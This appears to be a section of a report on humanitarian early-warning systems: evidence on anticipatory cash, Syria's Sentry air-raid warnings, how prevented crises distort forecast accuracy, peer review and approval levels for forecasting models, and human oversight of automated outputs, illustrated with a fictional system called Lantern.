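Whether FAO's financing facility for food crises exists yet depends on what counts as a launch. FAO launched it on 2 July 2025, according to *FAO introduces financing mechanism for food crises* (2025), a story from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. That September, FAO (2025) presented an "updated blueprint". In February 2026, PRIO wrote that the facility had not been launched and that the work was still research and development. In April 2026, VIEWS described its research with FAO on conflict triggers for insurance as preliminary.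 An agency that hopes to draw on the facility should ask for the date and size of its first payment.

FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* describes a newer scheme that focuses instead on protecting people from climate shocks and natural hazards. Six UN agencies, including FAO, launched the platform in November 2026 and aim to secure more than $3 billion for 75 million people by 2030. Money arranged in advance still makes up less than 2% of humanitarian funding worldwide.

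### What early action achieves

The best-known measurement comes from floods in Bangladesh. In July 2020, WFP sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households shortly before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. The recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. But WFP had not chosen the households at random, and the comparison group got no cash at all, so the study is better evidence that cash helps than that early cash helps more than late cash.

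In a randomised trial in north-east Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee, an aid group, paid some households before the worst of a flood and others the same sum afterwards. Those paid early took more precautions and resorted less to harmful ways of coping. The region has had an insurgency for years, so this is evidence from a conflict area, but flooding triggered the payments, not violence.

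A drought insurance policy in Syria paid out $7.9 million for nearly 120,000 people, or about $66 each, after satellite data on rainfall and vegetation crossed a set level. Coverager's *Parametric insurance delivers $7.9 million drought relief in Syria* presents the payout as proof that such finance can work in places affected by conflict. The payout proves that money can get through, but nobody has yet published a comparison of what happened to the families who received it and those who didn't.

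There is much less evidence on action triggered by forecasts of violence. Wagner and Jaime (2020) concluded that early action in conflict had to be part of wider work on disaster risk. According to Anticipation Hub's *Community conversation #26* (2025), the subject had only recently gone from an "emerging topic" to a priority. FAO held a workshop on impact evaluations in April 2026, and its programme, in Anticipation Hub's *Leveraging evidence for effective anticipatory action* (2026), includes the difficulty of running such evaluations in crises.

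Part of the gap comes from the definition of anticipatory action. In FAO and WFP's *Hunger Hotspots* (2026), the time for it ends once a shock has hit people's food and livelihoods, even if the effects will last. Most aid during a war therefore counts as emergency response. Acting early requires a forecast of new or sharply worse fighting, which is what the models predict least well.

### Minutes of warning in Syria

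It is easier to check whether warnings lead to protection for air raids than for most other dangers, because the harm comes soon after the first sign of danger and people can protect themselves. In Ukraine, researchers could use phone movements to estimate how many casualties would have been avoided if people had kept responding to alerts. In Syria, the main claim about protection concerns Sentry, a system that the American company Hala Systems launched in Idlib province in August 2016.

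Before Sentry, volunteers watched the sky and passed warnings by walkie-talkie to people who sounded sirens by hand. Sentry kept the watchers and automated the rest:

1. Observers report an aircraft's position in a phone app. Acoustic sensors and software that searches news and social media add further reports.
2. An algorithm checks the reports against each other and joins those about one aircraft into a track.
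3. It predicts the likely target and arrival time. A jet flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres a minute, so a sighting 80 kilometres away leaves about eight minutes.
4. Within seconds the system sends warnings to phones, radio stations and sirens.

Hospitals got coloured warning lights. Yellow meant a plane was within 25 to 50 kilometres, red meant the hospital itself was probably the target, and blue meant a strike had landed nearby and staff should expect wounded people.

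Hala Systems' *Milestone Four* (2016) covers the first 60 days. In September, Sentry gave some warning before 58% of the air strikes that Hala identified in Idlib, counting general warnings that did not name a sub-district. The average warning was 7.6 minutes, but Hala excluded circling aircraft, which may attack at once, and based the calculation on the system's own predicted arrival times. A third of the attacks came between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when observers struggled to see aircraft. The network was also fragile, with 14 active observers in direct contact with Hala. One of the most important could not send reports for several days after an injury.

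Hala sent 6,410 warnings in those 60 days and identified 286 attacks in Idlib, a ratio of about 22 to one. Some warnings were for neighbouring Aleppo, and one attack could produce several, but most warnings were probably not followed by a strike on the people who received them.

### How strong the casualty claim is

Hala has published several estimates of the lives saved. In 2018 its co-founder John Jaeger said that 27% fewer people died in air strikes where Sentry was in use, but he also said that reliable statistics were hard to come by (Arab News, *Air raid warning tech gives Syrians life-saving minutes*). Vision of Humanity's *Start up on a mission to save lives in conflict zones* gives the company's figure for that year as a 20–27% fall in casualty rates. *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023) reports Hala's estimates that timely warnings lowered mortality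 by 20–30% in Idlib and Eastern Ghouta in 2017 and 2018, and by 20% in 2019–20, when Hala estimated that 106 lives were saved.

All of these estimates come from the company, Hala. Hale and colleagues, whom Sentry's funder had hired to assess the grant, wrote that checking Hala's method was beyond their scope, yet they rated the benefits "very good". They did find that local partners agreed Sentry was faster and more reliable than anything they had used before, and that most users in a survey believed it had reduced deaths. These people may well be right, but they can't observe how many would have died without the warnings. Hala also proposed that Sentry had eased trauma and stress for 570,000 people, but the funder's reanalysis of the survey cut this to 162,000.

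Comparing deaths in warned and unwarned strikes can mislead because the strikes differ in other ways. Sentry missed many attacks at night, when families are at home and often asleep in one room. If night strikes kill more people for that reason, warned strikes will look less deadly even if nobody heeded a warning. The weapon and the target also affect how many people die. The first 286 attacks caused 243 deaths, so one hit on a crowded market could move the average.

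A stronger test would compare strikes by the same kind of aircraft on the same towns at the same hours, with and without a warning. Evaluators could use gaps in the service caused by an observer's illness or a failed server, which are unrelated to where the bombs fall, but not internet cuts during an offensive, which are related. They could also check Hala's figures. If the 106 lives saved are a 20% reduction, about 530 people would have died without the system and 424 did die. Evaluators could compare 424 with independent lists of air-strike deaths in the areas covered.

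Even a perfect test of Sentry would cover only part of the danger, because Sentry did not warn of artillery, mortars or missiles. Some facilities were afraid to install the devices because they thought a signal would reveal their position. Facebook changed its rules so that Sentry could no longer message subscribers who had been silent for 24 hours. Hale and colleagues also found that people did not always respond properly, especially when warnings were frequent, and attributed this to fatigue and apathy after years of air strikes. The 20% estimate for northern Syria is therefore weak evidence of what the same software would achieve elsewhere.

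### Warnings that people heard

Several warnings preceded the fall of El Fasher. In June 2024, the UN Security Council demanded that the Rapid Support Forces end their siege of the city. That December, the IPC projected famine there. In early October 2025, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for urgent action to prevent atrocities. The city fell about three weeks later, and evidence of mass killing appeared in satellite images within days.

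A more accurate forecast would have changed little, because the people receiving the warnings had few ways to act on them. Food convoys needed the besieging force's consent, and no government sent troops to protect the city. The remaining option was to put pressure on that force and on the states accused of supplying it. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials ignored the warnings, which calls for a duty to respond, or tried to act and failed, which calls for stronger tools.

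In Somalia in 2026, the obstacle was more often a lack of money. TIME Africa's *Beyond the Crisis*, an opinion piece whose authors include WFP's director of food security analysis, argues that global systems raised alerts about the drought but the alerts "were not connected to early action". By then 6.5 million people were short of food, nearly double the number in 2025. The increase doesn't prove that anyone ignored the alerts, since a severe drought would have raised the number even with a prompt response.

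The funding record is better evidence of whether warnings lead to protection. FAO and WFP estimate that aid for food in crisis countries fell by 59% between 2022 and 2025. Five countries, including Somalia, accounted for 44% of the fall in 2025, while the number of people in Phase 3 or worse in those countries rose by about 6 million. By June 2026, donors had provided only a third of the money requested in that year's humanitarian appeals.

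The *TIME Africa* article uses Somalia to argue for more spending on monitoring, which it puts at under $140 million a year worldwide. The example weakens that argument because the alerts arrived but no response followed. Monitoring still matters where it is failing, but a donor with a fixed sum for Somalia should ask whether another forecast would lead to any food aid.

### Why success looks like a false alarm

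In June 2026 FAO and WFP identified a risk of famine in Burhakaba, a Somali district where WFP gave food to 48,000 people. In November they announced famine risks in parts of Sudan and South Sudan, according to allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026). If famine never reached Burhakaba, that alone wouldn't show whether the food prevented it, the weather helped, or the risk was smaller than analysts feared.

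Preventing crises can greatly lower a warning system's measured precision. Suppose a system raises alarms in 50 districts, and 30 of them would have a crisis if nobody acted. Its true precision is 60%. If an agency sends aid to all 50 and prevents 12 of the crises, 18 still occur, and the measured precision is 36%. A system with a true precision of 45% would appear better if everyone ignored its alarms.

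Retraining can then cause harm. A model retrained on those 50 districts will lower its estimates for similar places to about 36%, the share that ended in crisis. If the agency acts only above 40%, it will stop sending aid, and the crises will return. Adding aid deliveries to the model's inputs helps only partly, because agencies send the most aid to the worst places, so the model may wrongly estimate that aid increases hunger.

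Providers can also misuse this argument by counting every false alarm as harm prevented. That claim is credible only if someone acted on the warning in time and the action was large enough to have prevented the harm.

Most of this problem goes away when people can avoid the harm without stopping the event. Sheltering does not prevent an airstrike, so an evaluator can compare Sentry's warnings with the strikes that occurred, and use deaths to assess how well the warnings protected people. Similarly, aid does not change the rainfall, so an evaluator can still check whether the rains failed as a drought warning predicted. This is rarely possible for forecasts of violence, because diplomacy or peacekeepers may prevent the violence itself.

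### Recording decisions

The easiest remedy is for the agency to document each warning before the outcome is known. It records who received the warning and when, what options they had, what they chose and why, and what they would have done without it. The agency later adds the date help arrived.

Suppose an agency receives 20 warnings in a year. Fourteen reach someone with the power to act, six change a decision, and in three cases help arrives before the harm. Better forecasts would do little for this agency until it learns why eight warnings reached someone who could act but didn't change a decision. A ministry that can't publish such records could let an outside reviewer read them after two years. The reviewer could then tell the VIEWS team, in general terms, which forecasts proved useful.

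Records also show when staff acted for reasons other than a warning. If they had already decided to send food before the alert, the delivery was not a result of the alert.

### Comparing places fairly

Few programmes can start everywhere at once, so a lottery can decide which of the equally needy places join first, and the rest can serve as a comparison until their turn. This is called a staggered rollout. Hala installed 426 warning devices at 261 sites over 17 months. If it had drawn lots among sites of similar risk, it could have compared sites that had alarms with sites still waiting for them.

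Deaths at any one site are too rare for a trial comparing sites with and without alarms, so the evaluator would measure how often staff moved patients or pupils to shelter before a strike. Sites where people can hear each other's sirens belong in the same group, because otherwise the comparison sites get the warning too. The war may also drive people from half the sites before the trial ends. It would be wrong to delay alarms that are ready to install just to keep a comparison group.

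When a fixed threshold triggers aid, the evaluator can compare districts just above it with those just below. If the threshold is 40%, districts at 41% and 39% face almost the same danger, but only the district at 41% gets help. The comparison fails if officials adjust figures to move districts across the threshold. IPC analysts place a cluster of areas just below the Phase 3 threshold, which is a reason to check for such adjustments first.

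### Scoring conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also state two probabilities, one if nothing changes and one if a named action takes place. FAO and WFP's warning for Sudan partly follows this form, giving a risk of famine in 14 areas if fighting intensifies and restrictions on aid and movement tighten. To score it, evaluators would have to define those conditions in advance, for example as fewer than a set number of food trucks a month, and attach a probability. They would score the forecast only in areas where the conditions were met.

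Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 districts a 60% chance of reaching Phase 4 without aid and a 25% chance with it. All 40 get aid, and 10 reach Phase 4. This matches the 25% forecast but doesn't test the 60% forecast or the claim that aid made a difference. Districts that miss out on aid are a poor test of the 60% forecast, since they often miss out because fighting has closed the roads, which also makes hunger worse. If there is only enough food for 30 of the 40 districts and their needs are equal, choosing the 30 by lottery would test both forecasts without reducing the aid delivered.

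## Approving, limiting and withdrawing a system

An evaluator who has accuracy scores, manipulation tests and delivery records still has to decide what people may use the system for. No humanitarian standard sets a minimum accuracy for any use. Existing standards mostly cover documentation, ethics and data handling, and few are binding.

*An introduction to human in the loop* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026) reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy. Most of this use comes from individuals taking up commercial tools, according to the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), which draws on 1,729 survey responses from more than 120 countries. An approval procedure therefore has to cover the analyst who pastes field reports into a chatbot as well as the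 forecasting system that the agency buys.

### How the UN's peer review works

The field's closest thing to an approval process began with Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a draft for consultation. The Centre for Humanitarian Data then tried it out on models from the Dutch Red Cross and the Danish Refugee Council and settled on five steps:

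1. The client, meaning the organisation that submits the model, fills in a model card. It covers the intended use, how the developers built and tested the model, and whether anyone is ready to use it.
2. A technical reviewer records the model's strengths and weaknesses in an evaluation matrix.
3. The client writes an implementation plan, which lists the actions that the model will inform.
4. An ethical reviewer completes an ethical matrix. Each row is a group with a stake in the model, each column is a way the model could fail, and a colour marks how serious the failure would be for that group.
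5. The Centre's moderator brings the findings together in a final report.

The matrix columns in the 2019 draft included false positives, false negatives, gaming and bias. According to Poirier in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, the current guidance lists 17 potential issues. The matrix has a row for the people at risk, but the 2019 draft left the reviewer and the client to fill it in.

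None of this is compulsory. Under the 2019 draft, the client also decided whether anyone else saw the results, so a missing report could mean either that nobody had reviewed the model or that the review had gone badly. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) also notes that the reviewers are volunteers working in their spare time, that they depend on what the client chooses to tell them, and that the client doesn't have to make the changes they recommend.

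The process is also slow. The draft estimated one to two months, but a review of a drought trigger in Niger took about eight, and the Centre for Humanitarian Data's review of a typhoon model in the Philippines took about ten. A conflict model that its developers retrain every month could be quite different by the time the review is published.

A review can also stop halfway, and the provider could still truthfully say that the UN had reviewed its model. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model predicts how many people in a country will be displaced one to three years ahead. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data completed only the first two steps of its review, because nobody could judge the ethical risks before deciding what the forecasts would trigger. The technical reviewers found that the model could not capture sudden displacement.

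Canada has a stricter rule for automated decisions in its own government. Projects above the lowest impact level need a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before using the system (Government of Canada, 2025). OCHA could adopt the same rule for any model that triggers the release of money.

### The review of CAST

The Centre has also reviewed CAST, ACLED's forecasts of violent events. The public description of the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2024), dated 26 September, is one sentence long and gives no findings, recommendations or verdict. An agency that reads "peer reviewed" in a proposal for CAST therefore learns only that a review took place. It should read the report along with the model card, evaluation matrix and any implementation plan, and look for the score on onsets of violence in quiet provinces, the comparison with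 a simple rule, and the action the reviewers had in mind.

It should also check which version the Centre reviewed. In autumn 2024 ACLED was scoring CAST by calendar month. ACLED now forecasts rolling four-week periods and can retune the model every week, so a favourable finding from 2024 may not apply to the current version.

A one-off review can't replace a monthly comparison of forecasts with recorded events. For September 2024, around the time of the review, ACLED (2024) recorded 2,460 more explosions and other remote attacks than its CAST system had forecast. Of the countries with at least 20 events, seven came within 5% of their forecast. The five largest misses were in Sudan, Lebanon and Ukraine, where the forecast was too low, and in Myanmar and Palestine, where it was too high. Israel greatly expanded its bombing of Lebanon that month, so anyone following the news would have known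 that the forecast there was out of date.

Outsiders need data to check a forecasting system's accuracy themselves. ACLED publishes accuracy figures alongside its CAST forecasts, but it restricts access to *CAST monthly results*, the file that compares past forecasts with observed events. An agency that plans to rely on CAST should get written agreement for access to the file before it approves the system.

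ACLED's founder, Clionadh Raleigh, separates short-term warning, which covers CAST, from prediction one to 30 years ahead, which often concerns new wars (Raleigh, 2025, *The Raleigh Report*). She writes of the latter that "no one has ever predicted anything surprising about actual conflict zones". The distinction favours her own organisation's product, but she also concedes a limit on its use. Her view supports approving CAST for monitoring places that are already violent, and gives no support for using it to find new wars.

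According to ACLED, staff at the UN's emergency fund, CERF, combine an index built partly on ACLED's event data with consultations and desk reviews before they allocate money. The fund is also working on a conflict model to inform the size of its grants, which would give the data more weight.

### A drought trigger under the same review

The findings for Niger are public in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Report* (2023), which covers a trigger that can release CERF money at any point from six months before the rainy season until one month into it. One part uses seasonal rainfall forecasts. The other uses measured rainfall and can catch a drought that the forecasts missed.

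The technical reviewer, from University College London, found the intended use appropriate and praised the addition of measured rainfall, but found that the forecasts matched rainfall records only weakly in the Maradi and Niamey regions. In the north the correlation was low or even negative. A negative correlation means that wetter forecasts tended to go with drier seasons. He recommended investigating the north, tailoring the model to individual areas and regularly comparing the forecasts with measured rain.

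An approving official would notice gaps in the report. It names the measures the developers used, such as the hit rate, but doesn't give their values, and it doesn't compare the trigger with a simple rule. It calls the model's fine spatial resolution, squares of about 5.5 kilometres, appropriate in one paragraph and too high in the next. It ends with recommendations, so a donor can't tell from it whether the forecast part should be allowed to release money for the north.

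OCHA wrote the model card and the implementation plan, and its own Centre ran the review. Both reviewers came from outside OCHA, which reduces the conflict of interest, but OCHA still decides what to do about their advice.

The ethical reviewer judged a false alarm more tolerable than a missed drought, because the planned activities help people even in years without one. That reasoning holds only if the activities are worth their cost in those years.

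A drought trigger is much easier to approve than a conflict trigger. Developers can rerun rainfall forecasts for decades of past seasons, rain gauges and satellites show within months whether a forecast was right, and agencies know what they will buy with the money. CAST forecasts the number of conflict events, but no particular action follows from a forecast of 40 events instead of 25.

### Other standards and whom they bind

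The main guidance for records of attacks is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2020. Investigators who follow it save the web address and source code of each page, along with any pictures or video, and note who collected them and when. They also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The protocol is advice, and judges decide for themselves what evidence to admit. It contains no accuracy test for a model that chooses which posts investigators read, so an agency should add one and store the model's version with every record.

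The charity Every Casualty published its Standards for Casualty Recording in 2016. These standards are also voluntary, and recorders who adopt them publish their definitions and correct their records when new information arrives.

Rules on personal data come closer to law. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, OCHA's revised data guidelines are a minimum standard for its own offices and implement the UN Secretariat's 2024 data protection policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross has binding data protection rules for itself and a handbook of advice for other organisations. These rules protect witnesses and aid recipients, but they do not cover whether a forecast is right. A map of districts may contain no personal data, so a system can comply fully and still mislead its users.

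Individual agencies have begun to write AI policies. UNHCR (2025), the UN's refugee agency, published a position on responsible and rights-based use. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve) argues that such policies can't close the governance gap alone, because the sector has no shared rules.

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a common framework funded by the British government, sorts uses of AI into three tiers by risk, from internal advice that is easy to reverse to systems that directly affect people's access to aid or protection. At every tier, the organisation keeps a "transparency card" with its decisions, test results and safeguards. Before launch, it names one person with the power to pause, change or close the system, and records a performance baseline so that it can tell later whether the system has got worse.

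The framework is not binding, and for now organisations sign off and monitor their own systems. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page for the newer version 1.2 (August 2026) describes independent assurance as the next step. McElhinney and colleagues also leave each organisation to choose its own tests and pass marks, so an agency could complete every form for a conflict model that does worse than a forecast of no change.

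### Three levels of approval

The three levels below are this report's own synthesis, and no existing standard uses them. At the lowest level, staff may read the forecasts as background information. At the middle level, an analyst must consider the forecast and may recommend action based on it. At the highest level, a forecast above a threshold triggers action without a further decision.

| Evidence | Background information | Input to an analyst | Automatic trigger |
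|---|---|---|---|
| Record against simple rules | A published backtest | Beats the best simple rule in the backtest, and at least six months of live forecasts show no collapse | Precision is above the threshold for the action, even at the low end of its plausible range |
| Onset recall | Published, however poor | Higher than the simple rule's for the same number of alarms | The same, with another way to release aid when the system misses |
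| Calibration | Stated probabilities set beside outcomes | Checked in the ranges the analysts use | Checked close to the trigger's threshold |
| Regions and groups | A map of places with too little data | Separate scores; approval only where the system beats the rule | The same, with scores for groups such as herders or displaced people |
| Robustness | A list of data sources | A test that removes one source at a time | The same, plus false reports, and an automatic stop when a source fails |
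| Accountability | A named person who corrects errors | A named official who can pause use | The same official, and someone on call who can stop a payment |
| Objections | A published address | A reply within a fixed time, from someone who can change the assessment | The same, and a way for places left out to ask for a review |

An agency approves each use of a system separately, so the same system can be background information for one decision and an analyst's input for another. It can also have different approval levels in different regions. Each approval should expire after a year so that someone has to renew it.

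The live record matters most at the highest level because a backtest can contain errors that only later data reveal. Drought triggers are a partial exception. A drought may come only once in several years, so the agency can accept rainfall forecasts rerun on many past seasons, provided the reruns used only information available at the time.

Calibration should have its own row because developers often skip it. In its 2022 study of conflict models, the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data listed the lack of calibration validation as a problem with models that predict risk.

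Agencies are more likely to treat objection as a formality than any other requirement. McElhinney and colleagues want people to know when automation shapes a decision about them, to understand how, and to be able to contest it. HLPE-FSN's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), a background note by a UN panel, warns that handing decisions to opaque systems weakens this ability. The people wronged by an early warning system are often those it overlooked. A displaced family does not know that a model rated its district as safe, so it can't complain about the forecast. A camp committee can, however, report that no survey team has visited since March.

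The agency should give such committees a contact in their own language and treat what they report as evidence about the data. Contacting an aid agency may endanger people in areas controlled by armed groups, so someone else should be able to object on their behalf. If a trigger pays within hours, an objection may arrive too late to change the first payment, but the agency can hold back part of the money for places the trigger wrongly left out.

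### Review that works and review that ratifies

The middle level depends on the analyst adding something to the forecast. HLS PILAC's *AI for Humanitarian Activities* (2026), a Harvard Law School legal framework for states, includes the question of whether the responsible person can exercise enough "cognitive agency" while relying on the tool. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, covers the same problem and rejects several assumptions, including that automation does not influence human judgment, that reviewers have the authority to decide, and that people and machines always do better together.

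Experiments support these doubts. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI ratings. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group judged 82% of scans correctly when the rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group judged 80% and 20% correctly.

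Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. If that carries over to conflict, analysts should improve forecasts most for new wars, where models are weak, and could make forecasts of continuing wars worse. However, the experiments tested people such as students and radiologists, not conflict analysts, who may wait a year to learn whether an alarm was right and so have little chance to notice a tool's patterns of error.

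Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by having them commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Explanations of the AI's answer helped less. Participants liked the effective designs least, so an agency should not choose a procedure by asking staff which they prefer.

Analysts should write down their own probability and reasons before they open the forecast. The agency can also decide in advance which cases always need a full review. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* gives uncertainty thresholds and sensitive contexts as examples of triggers. For early warning, a missing data source should also trigger a review. Reviewers need time, information that the model lacks and permission to disagree with it. If they must justify every rejection to a director but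 don't have to justify approvals, they will tend to approve forecasts by default.

To detect whether analysts are approving alarms without properly checking them, the agency can compare their approval rate with the system's precision. If precision is 30%, about 70 of every 100 alarms are false, so analysts who approve 98 of the 100 have caught at most two of the false ones. The agency can also add a few old false alarms, with the names and dates changed, to the queue and count how many the analysts approve.

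The International Rescue Committee made a similar choice about a chat assistant for displaced people. *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) reports that the organisation's staff tested the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, and that the share of answers that met its standards rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly one in four still failed, the organisation had a person check every answer and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

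That limit was sensible, but its value depends on how many bad answers the checkers caught. Out of 1,000 answers, 230 would fail, and checkers who caught four-fifths of those would still let 46 through. Staff also reported working about 70% faster with the tool, which is welcome only if they did not save time by checking less carefully.

### Monitoring and suspension

McElhinney and colleagues recommend a formal reassessment at least every three months for the busier or public-facing systems in the two higher tiers, and at least every six months for small internal ones. They also call for an immediate reassessment when the model, data or context changes. Each reassessment ends in one of five decisions: continue, adjust how staff use the system, send the problem to the supplier, pause, or close the system down. For software that acts by itself, which could include a trigger for anticipatory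 action, they also require a full log and a tested way to interrupt it.

Three months is a good interval for checking data feeds, complaints and overrides. It is too short for judging accuracy on rare events, because a system that covers 12 onsets a year will have only about three to be judged on. The agency should score accuracy on a running total and agree in advance on a result that forces a review.

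One such rule is to review the system when it has missed four of the last five onsets. If its true recall is 70%, it would miss four or more of any given five by chance about 3% of the time. If its recall has fallen to 30%, it would do so about 53% of the time. A similar rule is to review the system after ten false alarms in a row, which a system with a precision of 30% would also produce about 3% of the time.

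Other problems should suspend use at once, without waiting for a score:

- A data source stops, or its owner changes the definitions.
- The provider changes the model without telling the agency.
- Saved forecasts disappear or no longer match the agency's copies.
- Evidence emerges that the output helped an armed group or exposed a witness.
- The accountable official leaves and nobody takes over.

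Suspension is easier to order if staff know what to use instead, so the approval should name the fallback, usually the best simple rule and a list of people to call. The system should keep producing forecasts during the suspension, hidden from users, because the evaluator will need them to judge whether it has recovered. An agency should be suspicious of a system with no recorded problems. McElhinney and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents is not evidence of safe operation and may only mean that nobody is reporting them.

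### One fictional system through the levels

Suppose a system called Lantern forecasts whether violence will break out within three months in each of 200 quiet districts. Its backtest covers five years and 60 onsets. Lantern raised 140 alarms, 42 of them correct, so its recall was 70% and its precision 30%. The best simple rule, which raises an alarm for any quiet district that borders a violent one, caught 27 onsets with the same number of alarms.

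Lantern has also published six months of live forecasts. In that time it raised 13 alarms, three of them correct (23% precision), and caught three of five onsets (60% recall). The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 54%, and the true recall from 15% to 95%. The live results show no collapse in performance, but there are too few cases to confirm the backtest. Measuring recall to within ten percentage points would take about 80 onsets, or nearly seven years.

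**Background information.** The agency approves this use at once, on condition that the map shows the scores and marks districts with too little data.

**Input to an analyst.** The agency approves this use for a year because Lantern beats the simple rule by 15 onsets and the agency has checked its calibration, regional scores and dependence on each source. Lantern raises about 28 alarms a year, which take an analyst about 56 days to check at two days each. If the analysts dismissed half the false alarms and wrongly dismissed four of the 42 real ones, precision would rise to 44% and recall would fall to 63%. Lantern also misses about four onsets a year, so the analysts keep their own list of worrying places.

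The agency considers letting Lantern trigger two actions automatically. Each is justified only if the chance of violence exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. Cash grants would cost $500,000 and avert half of a $2 million loss, so their threshold is 50%. Lantern falls short of this, even with the analysts' help. Medical kits would cost $30,000 and avert a fifth of a $1 million loss, so their threshold is 15%. Lantern passes in the backtest, but the plausible range from live use starts at 5%. The agency refuses the automatic trigger for now and sets a date to review the decision. If 12 of the first 40 live alarms proved right, the plausible range would be 17% to 47%, which is above the threshold for medical kits. At 28 alarms a year, reaching 40 would take about 17 months.

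Two months after the approval, a donor stops paying for the network of local radio monitors that supplied Lantern's reports from the north. The agency suspends analysts' use of the forecasts the same day. The provider retrains Lantern without the reports and repeats the backtest:

| Area | Onsets | Simple rule | Lantern before | Lantern without radio reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 9 caught, 55 alarms | 16 caught, 50 alarms | 2 caught, 20 alarms |
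| Elsewhere | 40 | 18 caught, 85 alarms | 26 caught, 90 alarms | 25 caught, 85 alarms |
| Total | 60 | 27 caught, 140 alarms | 42 caught, 140 alarms | 27 caught, 105 alarms |

In the north, the reduced Lantern now misses 18 of 20 onsets and does far worse than the simple rule. Elsewhere it performs almost as well as before. A manager who saw only the totals might let it continue everywhere, because overall it catches as many onsets as the simple rule with fewer alarms.

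The agency lets analysts use Lantern again outside the north. In the north it switches to the simple rule and weekly calls to local contacts, and tells the district committees there why the alerts have changed. The map marks the northern districts "no forecast", because readers would take a pale colour to mean peace. Before analysts can use Lantern there again, it needs a replacement source, a new backtest in which it beats the simple rule in the north, and three months of live forecasts for the north that staff save but don't use. If the provider can't supply these before the year's approval runs out, the agency withdraws Lantern from the north and keeps Lantern's old forecasts as a test for the next system it is offered.
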